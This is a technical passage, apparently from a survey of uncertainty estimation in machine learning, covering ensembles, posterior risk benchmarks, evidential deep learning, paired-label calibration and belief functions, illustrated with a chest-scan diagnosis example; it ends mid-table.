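The spread of an ensemble can reflect only differences between its members, so it excludes approximation error and estimation bias, which affect all members in the same way. The members of a deep ensemble also train on the same data, so their spread measures procedural uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

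Bias does not simply vanish from the report, however. It turns up as aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues explain this for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The network has two outputs, a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance at that input. The training loss is lowest when the estimated variance equals the average squared gap between the prediction and the observed values. Part of that gap is noise and part is the network's own error:

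expected noise estimate = true noise variance + (true mean − prediction)²

Suppose the true mean is 3, the noise variance is 0.01, and every network in the ensemble predicts 2. Each network then learns a noise variance of about 1.01. Since the networks agree, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. The ensemble therefore treats all of the variance as noise, although only 0.01 of it is noise and the rest comes from the error in the predicted mean.

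Something similar can happen in classification if a fine pattern in the lung separates the diseased patients with scans like D's from the healthy ones, but none of the five networks can detect it. All five would give about 0.60, and the entropy method would count nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric, so D's row in the table would be the same.

### Wrong and unanimous

To demonstrate this, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem in which they knew the true function:

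y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

The standard deviation of the noise is x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times with very little noise. Beyond 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise grows. An ideal method would report epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and aleatoric uncertainty above it.

On the left, the deep ensemble's predictions missed the true curve, it greatly overestimated the noise, and its members hardly disagreed. When the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, the disagreement shrank further, but the predictions in the difficult region remained biased.

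To measure the variance the ensemble left out, they drew 20 new datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points, the average variance between these 200 networks was 0.041, whereas the ensemble's estimate was 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. Bagging did no better. They repeated this with records of more than a million New York taxi trips, split into 100 separate training sets. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, and the full variance was 0.0129.

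Their practical advice is to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately. The lower-bound advice suits ensembles but fits some of their other results poorly. With 100 points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance of 2.131, about fifty times the reference value, which they attribute to its failure to learn the function. Checking for bias on held-out patients can reveal a systematic error on common types of scan, but not on scans like B's if the held-out set contains none.

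### Grading an estimate of ignorance

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can't be checked against observed outcomes the way weather forecasts can. Grading them requires knowing what a perfect learner should believe after seeing the same data. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which this is known.

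They kept the input columns of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, but replaced the real outcomes with synthetic ones. To generate these, they drew a function at random from a chosen prior, computed its value for each row and added noise of known size. Because they knew the prior and the noise, they could use Bayes' rule to compute the correct posterior, either exactly or with 1,000 samples. They used three families of priors, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training rows, one of which left the outermost fifth of the inputs without training data. This produced 312 conditions, each repeated ten times.

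Their standard for a model's uncertainty at an input is its posterior risk, meaning the loss we should expect from its prediction, averaged over all the functions that the correct posterior still allows. For squared error it has three parts:

posterior risk = noise variance + posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)²

The noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the other two terms are the epistemic part. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap, which measures how far the prediction of the model in use is from the best possible prediction from the same data. If the noise variance is 0.2, the posterior variance 0.5 and the posterior mean 3, a model that predicts 5 has a deployment gap of 4 and an epistemic uncertainty of 4.5. A measure based on posterior variance alone would put the epistemic uncertainty at 0.5.

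One could instead measure a model's excess loss, which is how much worse it does than someone who knew the true function. Wizgall and colleagues reject this as a definition because of lucky guesses. If a model happens to be right in a region without data, as with patient B, its excess loss is zero, even though the data could not have shown that it was right. Posterior risk still counts the uncertainty here because it averages over all the functions that might have been true.

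They also derive a version for classifiers, in which the deployment gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct averaged probability and the score. This version resolves a puzzle from the previous section, where a score of 0.98 limited B's epistemic uncertainty to at most 0.14 bits. Suppose the correct belief about scans like B's is the flat Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. The uncertainty about the rate contributes 0.28 bits, as before, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.98 adds 1.84 bits, so B's epistemic uncertainty is 2.12 bits. If the correct belief about A is Beta(490, 10), with a mean of 0.98, A has no gap and its epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.001 bits.

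### Which methods came closest

Wizgall and colleagues used 17 methods to rank inputs from least to most uncertain and compared each ranking with the correct one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged across methods from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The best methods were a version of SNGP that also estimates noise and a method that uses two Gaussian processes, one for the function and one for the noise. The order of the methods changed little between datasets, noise patterns and priors. Methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

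For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than the posterior risk, because most of the methods compute a variance, such as the spread between ensemble members or the width of the Gaussian in a Laplace approximation. None of these variances includes the deployment gap. To calculate the gap, a method would need the correct posterior mean, and it could then close the gap by predicting that mean.

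An outside check on the errors might still give some idea of the gap. One of the 17 methods, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second network to predict the first network's squared errors on held-out data, then subtracts the noise. It was one of the two worst methods. This implementation subtracted the same amount of noise everywhere, so where the noise varied, some of it was counted as epistemic uncertainty.

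The benchmark also shows why distance-awareness helps. Wizgall and colleagues added SNGP's limit on stretching to eight other neural-network methods. It raised the correlation with posterior risk by about 0.10 for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, including Laplace. For comparison, they also tried a stronger penalty on large weights, which raised the correlation by at most half as much. For the Laplace methods, the improvement was larger where the limit did more to preserve distances. Deep ensembles and dropout sampling did not benefit, since they estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, not from distances between features.

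### From regression to classifiers

All these experiments predicted numbers from tables with 4 to 21 columns. The definition of posterior risk also applies to classifiers, as does the argument that a spread cannot include the deployment gap. But the ranking of the methods may not carry over. In regression, a network can output the prediction and the noise separately, whereas in classification a single probability determines both. A chest scan is also very different from a dozen columns of measurements. SNGP's success on the wine and concrete data is a reason to try it on scans, but not evidence that it would beat an ensemble there.

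Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested image classifiers more directly. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability and computed each classifier's regret, which is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss possible under those probabilities. If 90% of people say "cat", the rest say "dog", and the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.6, its regret under the cross-entropy loss is 0.33 bits. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where the regret is high.

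On CIFAR-10H, however, regret and total expected loss put the images in almost the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.99. A method that measured only total uncertainty would therefore do nearly as well on this test as one that could separate the two kinds. On two datasets where regret and total loss clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between the two. Using both of a method's estimates, aleatoric and epistemic, instead of the better one alone typically reduced the shortfall by only 4% and 9% on the two datasets. So current methods seem to separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly, at least on these images.

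Regret also has the problem with lucky guesses, because it compares the classifier with the truth. Paplhám and colleagues measured it on images that resemble the training images, so we can learn little about patient B from their test.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a test

Most researchers test epistemic uncertainty with out-of-distribution detection, which seems well suited to B. They train a classifier on one collection of images, add images from another at test time, and check whether the unfamiliar images get higher epistemic uncertainty. The usual measure of success, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

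Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, ran this test on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy method, did better than two alternatives. It scored 0.88 with dropout sampling and 0.94 with Laplace when CIFAR-100 was the unfamiliar collection, but only 0.71 and 0.79 when it was ImageNet-O, a harder collection. A different measure, based on the loss that simply counts errors, performed well for choosing which examples to label.

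A high AUROC is useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but it is weaker evidence that the epistemic estimate is right. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and a detector based on those features got an AUROC of 0.537. Conversely, a familiar image can be ambiguous, as D's scan is. Li and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor Bayesian methods remove this mismatch between unfamiliarity and uncertainty.

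Paplhám and colleagues make the objection precise. The best possible detector ranks inputs by how much more common they are in the unfamiliar collection than in the familiar one, and this ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier's errors. A scan from a new, brighter scanner may be unlike anything in the training data and still show the disease plainly, in which case the classifier may do as well as anyone could. When they ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H by detection and by regret, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for similar unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very different ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because retraining the networks left the ranking by regret nearly unchanged. The two rankings agreed more when the task was judging people's ages from photographs, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

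Wizgall and colleagues had a better standard for comparison, since they knew the correct posterior. They trained their methods on white wines and checked whether red wines got higher epistemic uncertainty. As a group, the red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and distance to the training data alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Most of the methods that did well on this task had also done well in the main benchmark.

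They then picked red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and their correct posterior variance was 1.36 times that of the white wines. Deep ensembles now came first, with an AUROC of 0.67, while SNGP scored 0.55. The ranking now had little or no connection with the main benchmark. SNGP followed the correct uncertainty much better than the ensembles did among the white wines, but did not reflect its rise for the red ones. This was one pair of datasets, with only 134 wines of each colour on average after matching, but it shows that the choice of unfamiliar inputs can change which method looks best.

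### The Bayesian reply

A defender of Bayesian learning can accept all of this but deny that it counts against the theory, blaming bad priors and crude approximations instead. Ensembles and dropout sampling only roughly approximate a posterior, so they naturally miss things. With the right prior and exact calculation, the defender would argue, the averaged prediction is the posterior mean and the deployment gap is zero.

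The benchmark supports this claim about the ideal case. The correct posteriors gave 90% intervals for the true function at each input, and these intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. But Wizgall and colleagues chose the prior themselves and drew the true function from it. Someone who trains a classifier on chest scans has to use a prior without knowing whether it is correct.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, tested whether approximation is to blame when Bayesian networks fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers becomes a Gaussian process, and for some problems its posterior can be calculated exactly. They found that, with common architectures, the exact uncertainty did not reflect the distribution that generated the data and was unsuitable for detecting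 unfamiliar inputs. Networks of ordinary size behaved similarly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Better approximations alone would therefore not solve the problem.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) stresses the importance of the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights jointly determine. Engineers rarely choose a prior for what it implies about unfamiliar scans. Even a bell curve around zero for every weight, which looks neutral, can heavily favour some functions over others far from the data.

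A good prior does not always produce high uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, either. Suppose the prior allows only a few functions and the data rule out all but one. The posterior is then certain about every input, familiar or not, and this certainty is justified if the prior was right. Low uncertainty about an unfamiliar scan is therefore not necessarily a mistake, which is another reason to be careful with detection tests.

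*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* also argues that generalising well trades off against being uncertain about unfamiliar data. If the prior leaves the system uncertain about every new kind of scan, the system will refer many patients to the doctor whenever the hospital buys a scanner. If the prior assumes that patterns in old scans also hold in new ones, the system will classify many of those patients correctly but will sometimes be confidently wrong. The two candidate networks from the start of this section show how much the choice can matter. With even odds between them, correctly applying Bayes' rule to the training scans gives B a score of 0.50, and the doctor gets the case. With odds of 99 to 1, the same rule and scans give B a score of 0.97, and the system answers by itself.

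## Whether training can reward a truthful report of ignorance

Some researchers have tried to obtain a second-order distribution more directly than with ensembles or Bayesian networks, by training a single network to output one for each scan. They use the same labelled scans as before. A proper scoring rule already rewards accurate probabilities, so it seems reasonable to hope that a suitable loss could also reward accurate reports of ignorance.

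### A network that outputs its own evidence

The best-known method of this kind is evidential deep learning. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax in the last layer with a function such as the ReLU, so that the network gives each class a number that cannot be negative. They call this number the evidence for the class. Adding 1 to each class's evidence gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. With K for the number of classes and S for the sum of the parameters:

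probability of class k = (evidence for k + 1) / S

belief in class k = evidence for k / S

uncertainty = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. In an example with ten classes, the network assigns 40 units of evidence to the first class and none to the others. The parameters are then 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the others, and their sum, S, is 50. The belief in the first class is 0.8, its probability is 0.82 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence for any class, the distribution is flat and the uncertainty is 1.

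This design ties high scores to large amounts of evidence. With two classes, a probability of 0.98 for "diseased" requires evidence of at least 48, which gives Beta(49, 1). A network that found no evidence in patient B's scan would output Beta(1, 1) and a score of 0.50. But the evidence is an output of the network, not a count of cases, and it reflects the amount of relevant data only if the training loss makes it do so.

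Sensoy and colleagues used the squared error, averaged over all the probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution allows. With pₖ for the probability of class k, and yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it works out as

loss = sum over classes of [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)]

The first part of the loss is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the distribution. If the network outputs Beta(49, 1), the loss is 0.0016 for a diseased patient and 1.92 for a healthy one. If it outputs Beta(1, 1), the loss is 0.67 for either patient.

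They also added a penalty for misleading evidence, meant to push the total evidence towards zero for images that the network cannot classify. The training program removes the evidence for the correct class and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the remaining distribution and the flat one. The weight of this penalty rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

The first demonstration, on a handwritten "1" that was gradually rotated, was encouraging. An ordinary network classified the digit with high scores as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, and as a 5 at larger angles. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

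### How the loss rewards false certainty

Without the penalty, the loss is flawed because a network can always lower it by raising the evidence for both classes and keeping the mean fixed. For a single patient, the loss is 0.667 for Beta(1, 1) but only 0.5005 for Beta(500, 500), whether the patient turns out to be diseased or healthy. The two distributions have the same mean and therefore the same error, but the second has less variance.

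A network can report a distribution over probabilities and be trained on the loss averaged over that distribution. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that with any convex loss, including the Brier score and cross-entropy, the best report puts all its weight on a single probability, however few cases the network has seen. This is because the loss at the mean prediction is never higher than the average loss over the distribution.

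The penalty pushes the other way, toward the flat distribution, but it doesn't depend on how much data there is. Suppose half of the patients with a certain kind of scan have the disease, and the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence from the flat distribution. Among distributions of the form Beta(c, c), the total loss is lowest near c = 4.7, whether there are ten patients or ten million, because each patient adds the same loss and the same penalty. With a weight of 0.001, the best value is near c = 500, which is about right after 1,000 cases. But the same weight applies to every kind of scan, including those with three cases.

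Bengs and colleagues required a good loss to make uncertainty shrink as data accumulate and disappear in the limit. They proved that a penalty with too small a weight fails the first requirement and one with too large a weight fails the second. Their proofs don't rule out intermediate weights that meet both, although no fixed weight works in the example above. When they simulated ten tosses of a fair coin, the loss-minimising belief was completely certain at a weight of 0.00001 and almost flat at a weight of 10. Engineers could lower the weight as the training set grows, but then they would be setting the uncertainty themselves.

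### Why a better loss would not help

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no loss rewards a truthful report of ignorance. Suppose a forecaster has a second-order belief about p, the rate of disease among patients with a certain kind of scan. The forecaster submits a report R, which can be any second-order distribution, and then sees one patient's diagnosis. The loss is L(R, diseased) or L(R, healthy).

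1. If the rate were known to be p, the expected loss would be p × L(R, diseased) + (1 − p) × L(R, healthy).
2. Since the forecaster does not know p, this has to be averaged over the forecaster's belief.
3. The two losses do not depend on p, so averaging simply replaces p with its mean, m.
4. The expected loss is therefore m × L(R, diseased) + (1 − m) × L(R, healthy).

This expression depends on the belief only through its mean, m. Suppose one forecaster believes Beta(1, 1) and another believes Beta(500, 500). Both beliefs have m = 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss for both forecasters. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no loss can make the truth the only best report for each. The same linearity in p made the two urns interchangeable for a single bet.

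A larger training set does not change this. It improves the forecaster's beliefs, but the total loss is still a sum of losses on single labels, and none of those losses rewards the forecaster for truthfully reporting the width of a belief.

The Brier score of the mean at least does not penalize a truthful report of ignorance, because it ignores everything in the report except the mean. An ignorant forecaster can submit Beta(1, 1) without penalty, but Beta(500, 500) would get the same score. One case of the theorem in the 2023 paper appears to rule out even this loss, although the loss meets the theorem's stated conditions. This looks like an error in the theorem, but the four steps above do not depend on it.

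According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem arises because a second-order distribution describes a probability, but the loss compares it with a diagnosis. Scoring the distribution properly would require observing the probabilities themselves, which nobody does. They conclude that learning to estimate a model's ignorance has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which brings back the difficulty that evidential learning seemed to avoid.

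### Evidential networks in practice

A trained network might still behave better than the theory suggests. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested this on an artificial problem with one input and two classes, where the true probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets from the same process, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. An evidential network trained on just one of these sets should ideally output a distribution about as wide as that variation.

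Without a penalty, networks trained on the averaged loss output very narrow distributions, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Other evidential methods apply the loss only to the mean of the distribution. Many distributions then have exactly the same loss, so the data can't determine which one the network learns. Across 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples with different random starting weights, the parameters of these networks differed widely.

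A penalty made both kinds of training more stable, but the distributions stayed far from the reference at every weight the researchers tried, up to 0.5. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of uncertainty for the training examples that depends on the weight.

The reference leaves out shared bias, as an ensemble's spread does, so a mismatch with the reference is not conclusive. But the false certainty and the differences between runs are problems whatever standard is used.

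Evidential networks often detect unfamiliar images well, as with the rotated digit. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking images by uncertainty. A hospital could use such a network to pick out its ten most unusual scans, but it should not treat an uncertainty of 0.04 as a measurement of how much the network doesn't know.

Later papers have extended the negative results more than they have weakened them. Jürgens and colleagues covered regression and counts as well as classification. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers relevance from users' clicks, states that its training does not in theory lead to the right distribution. It still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, with an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) takes its training objective from possibility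 theory, a different way of representing ignorance.

### Two labels for the same input

The impossibility argument assumes that the forecaster sees one label at a time. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and ask for two independent labels of the same input.

One forecaster knows that a coin is fair. Another knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss, but the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the second gives it 1/2.

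| Outcome | Coin known to be fair | Two-headed or two-tailed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An ordinary proper scoring rule now rewards the truth when it is applied to the pair of tosses. If the second forecaster treats the tosses as independent and gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25, the cross-entropy loss is 1.39. Reporting 0.5 for two heads and 0.5 for two tails halves the loss to 0.69. The first forecaster should not copy that report, because the loss would be infinite if the two tosses differed.

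The general rule follows from the fact that, for a given p, the probability of two heads is p². Averaged over a second-order belief, this is

probability of two heads = mean² + variance

Subtracting the squared mean from the probability of two heads therefore gives the variance of the belief, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other. The flat belief Beta(1, 1) gives two heads a probability of 1/3 and has a variance of 0.083, while Beta(500, 500) gives 0.25025 and has a variance of 0.00025. Because these two beliefs give two heads different probabilities, a loss on pairs of flips can distinguish them.

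To apply this to a network, Johnson and colleagues train it to predict the first label from the input, and then the second label from the input and the first label. They call it cheating when the first label changes the prediction for the second. A network that already outputs the true probability has nothing to gain from the first label, since the two labels are independent draws. If the first label does help, the network was missing something about the input. The estimated variance for a label is

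variance = score × (score after seeing the same label once − score)

For the fair coin this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for the two-headed or two-tailed coin it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

### What the theorem guarantees

A trained network has no stated beliefs, so the theorem is about groups of inputs that the network does not distinguish. A network is second-order calibrated if its score and variance match the mean and variance of the true probabilities within each group. The theorem is that a network with calibrated predictions for pairs is second-order calibrated for single labels. Conversely, each second-order calibrated score and variance corresponds to exactly one calibrated prediction for pairs. With more than two classes, a table of covariances replaces the single variance.

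The 1,000 patients from the first section all scored 0.98, but the true probability was 1 for 960 of them and 0.5 for the other 40. If one could draw two independent diagnoses for each scan, both would be "diseased" with probability 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.97. Subtracting 0.98² leaves a variance of 0.0096, which matches the grouping loss calculated in that section and can be found without identifying the 40 patients.

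The variance also limits how far the true probability can be from the score. For at least 95% of inputs with a variance of 0.0001, the true probability lies within 0.045 of the score. With a variance of 0.0096, the margin grows to 0.44. These margins describe a group of inputs and may not hold for a particular patient. They also require calibrated predictions for pairs. For two classes, however, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct the margins of a poorly calibrated network with a held-out set of pairs.

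A classifier can be second-order calibrated and still be poor. The program that prints 0.30 for everyone in the clinic would be second-order calibrated if it also printed the variance of the true probabilities among the clinic's patients. If a good enough reader could diagnose every patient with certainty from the scan, that variance would be 0.21. The doctor could learn from this variance, but not from the 0.30 alone, that the scans contain information the program does not use.

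### Testing paired training

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each photograph. They first trained all the networks on a related collection with three labels per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and half for testing. The paired networks learned to predict two randomly chosen people's labels together. The other methods received the same two labels as separate examples, so paired training did not use more data.

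For each image, the researchers compared a method's estimated variance with the actual squared error of its scores, again treating the shares of labels as the true probabilities. They repeated the test on a harder version with more classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. The table gives values summed over the classes and averaged over the test images.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
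|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Paired labels, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Paired labels, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate did not change. Paired SNGP's estimates stayed close to the actual error on both versions. When the researchers grouped the original images by estimated variance, the gap between the estimate and the actual error within each group averaged 0.009 for paired SNGP, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.377 for the evidential network. SNGP classified 94.9% of the images correctly with or without paired training.

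Some paired networks overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, which are impossible for a calibrated network. The researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. Each training example contained two randomly chosen true statements about the same digit. They divided the probability the model gave each generated statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it once. This ratio is 1 if the model's probability is correct, and 1 minus the ratio limits how often the statements can be false. The limit generally held in the tests. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" had a ratio of 0.25. A few malformed statements had ratios of around 10,000, although a calibrated model's ratio cannot exceed 1.

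In a third experiment, a model learned routes across a frozen lake from experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Simple imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With a filter based on the same ratio, it crossed when it could see the patch and otherwise went around the lake.

### Where second labels come from

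Pairs of labels are rare in medicine because a health outcome happens only once per patient (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024, *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*). The method needs a second, independent outcome for someone with exactly the same scan. Looking again at patient D's confirmed diagnosis would just give the same diagnosis.

Two radiologists can label the same scan independently, but the network then learns how often radiologists would call such a scan diseased, not how often such scans come from patients with the disease. If all radiologists make the same mistake about some pattern, their labels agree, and the estimated variance can be zero even though the score is wrong.

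Second labels are easier to get when the label is a person's judgement, as with the CIFAR-10H photographs. They are also easier to get when a small network learns to imitate a large one, because engineers can sample as many answers from the large network as they like.

With more labels per input, engineers can learn more than the variance. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of the distribution of the true probability p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Recovering the whole distribution takes many more labels. With two classes, and using their measure of distance between distributions, their general guarantee limits the error from having finitely many labels to 0.1 for 100 labels per input and 0.01 for 10,000.

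The method can also be added to an existing classifier. Engineers collect held-out inputs that received the same score, obtain k labels for each, and record how often each combination of labels occurs. Suppose a classifier gives many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. If the X-rays are truly ambiguous, pairs of labels will disagree half the time. If half the X-rays clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, the pairs will always agree.

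This gives the entropy method's aleatoric part a firmer meaning. Wimmer and colleagues had objected that the 0.72 bits for a flat belief came from treating all values of p as equally common. If the network's flat second-order distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities in the group, all values of p are equally common there, and 0.72 bits is the correct average for those scans.

None of this helps much with patient B, because the guarantees concern inputs from the population that supplied the labels, and scans like B's are very rare in that population. A network trained on pairs still has to extrapolate to B's scan, and its variance there can be as arbitrary as its score.

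Pairs of labels could reveal more about patient C. Suppose 98% of patients with C's framing have the disease, and the lung tissue in each scan is enough to settle the diagnosis. The network uses only the framing and gives all these patients a probability of 0.98. Two independent labels for the same scan would always agree, so the estimated variance would be 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. This would show that the network fails to use important information in the scans, but not that it relies on the framing.

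### Predicting several patients together

Hospitals rarely have two outcomes for one scan, but they have many scans with one outcome each. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband et al., 2021) evaluates networks by their joint predictions for several inputs. Suppose two new patients' scans show the same unfamiliar pattern, and a network gives each patient a 50% chance of disease. If the pattern is known to carry a 50% risk, the chance that both patients have the disease is 25%. If the pattern either always means disease or never does, and it is unclear which, the chance is 50%. A loss computed on both labels together can distinguish these cases, so the argument about single labels does not apply to it.

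Epistemic neural networks take a random number, the epistemic index, as an additional input. Each value of the index gives different scores, much as each member of an ensemble would. For a joint prediction, the program multiplies the scores for all the patients at one value of the index, repeats this for many values, and averages the products. The epinet, one version of this design, adds a fixed random network and a trainable part that corrects it. Training can cancel the random differences on familiar inputs, but they may remain on unfamiliar ones.

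Joint prediction needs no second labels, but it depends on an assumption about which patients share the same unknown rate. Two labels of one scan certainly share a rate, but with two different scans the network has to infer whether what it learns about one applies to the other. In the CIFAR-10H experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the epinet estimated an average error of 0.015 when the actual figure was 0.071, but that experiment tested variances for single images, not the joint predictions that Osband and colleagues had in mind.

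### Checking calibration at each level of uncertainty

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) tries to check second-order distributions with ordinary single labels. The paper calls a classifier epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the outcome equals the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose patients A and B both score 0.98, but B's distribution is wider. Ordinary calibration puts them in one group, where the many patients like A could hide errors on the few like B. Epistemic calibration requires that 98% of the patients of each kind have the disease.

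Hoarau restates the condition as a requirement that the average squared distance between the distribution's values and the observed frequency equal the distribution's variance. This tests whether the mean matches the frequency, not whether the reported variance is right, because the average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the frequency. If a group has a mean of 0.98 and a frequency of 0.60, the two sides differ by 0.38², or 0.144, whatever variance the classifier reports. Any calibrated classifier therefore passes, even one that reports no epistemic uncertainty, such as the program that prints 0.30 for everyone.

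The check can still find groups whose scores are wrong. Hoarau applied it to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the classification problem turned into ten yes-or-no tasks. Dropout sampling and DropConnect, a variant that switches off individual weights instead of units, did well. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simple simulated data that fitted its assumptions, but was one of the worst methods on the photographs.

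To check the score for patients like B, the hospital would have to compare it with the rate of disease among held-out scans of the same unfamiliar kind. It would need enough of these scans with confirmed diagnoses, and it could also use them to estimate the rate directly.

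## Answers weaker than a probability: sets of probabilities, belief functions and conformal prediction

A second-order distribution makes a precise claim about a probability, even when it is meant to express ignorance. Someone who adopts the flat Beta(1, 1) for scans like patient B's holds that the rate of disease is exactly as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. Manchingal (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that a learner without evidence has no basis for such a claim, and that supposedly uninformative priors depend on how one describes the unknown quantity.

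Suppose two patients have scans like B's. If p is the rate of disease, the chance that both have it is p². A doctor who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either. But the probability that p is below 0.5 is 0.5 under a flat distribution over p and 0.25 under a flat distribution over p². The doctor has to pick one distribution, and no evidence favours either.

Manchingal wrongly includes the prior of the statistician Harold Jeffreys in this criticism. Jeffreys designed it to give the same answer under either description. For a rate, it is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which still assigns definite probabilities, such as about 20% to the rate being below 0.1.

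### Three ways to claim less

Manchingal illustrates the alternative with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness says the murderer was a man, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk, in which case the testimony is worthless. The evidence therefore gives 0.8 to "Peter or John". A probability distribution has to divide that 0.8 between the two men, even though the evidence doesn't show how.

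The theory of belief functions, which goes back to Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, leaves it undivided. A mass function assigns non-negative numbers that add up to 1 to sets of answers. Here {Peter, John} has a mass of 0.8, and {Peter, John, Mary} has the other 0.2. Two numbers then describe any statement A:

belief in A = total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A

plausibility of A = total mass of the sets that overlap A

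A credal set uses a collection of probability distributions to describe the same evidence. The set is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Here it contains every distribution that gives Mary a probability of at most 0.2. A statement's belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions give it.

Possibility theory gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, and at least one answer must get 1. A possibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against the answer. The possibility of a set is the highest value among its members, not their sum. The necessity of a statement, which plays the role of belief, is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. If the suspects Peter and John each get 1 and Mary gets 0.2, then "a man did it" has a necessity of 0.8, because its opposite, "Mary did it", has a possibility of 0.2.

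| Statement | Belief, lowest probability or necessity | Plausibility, highest probability or possibility | Mass split equally |
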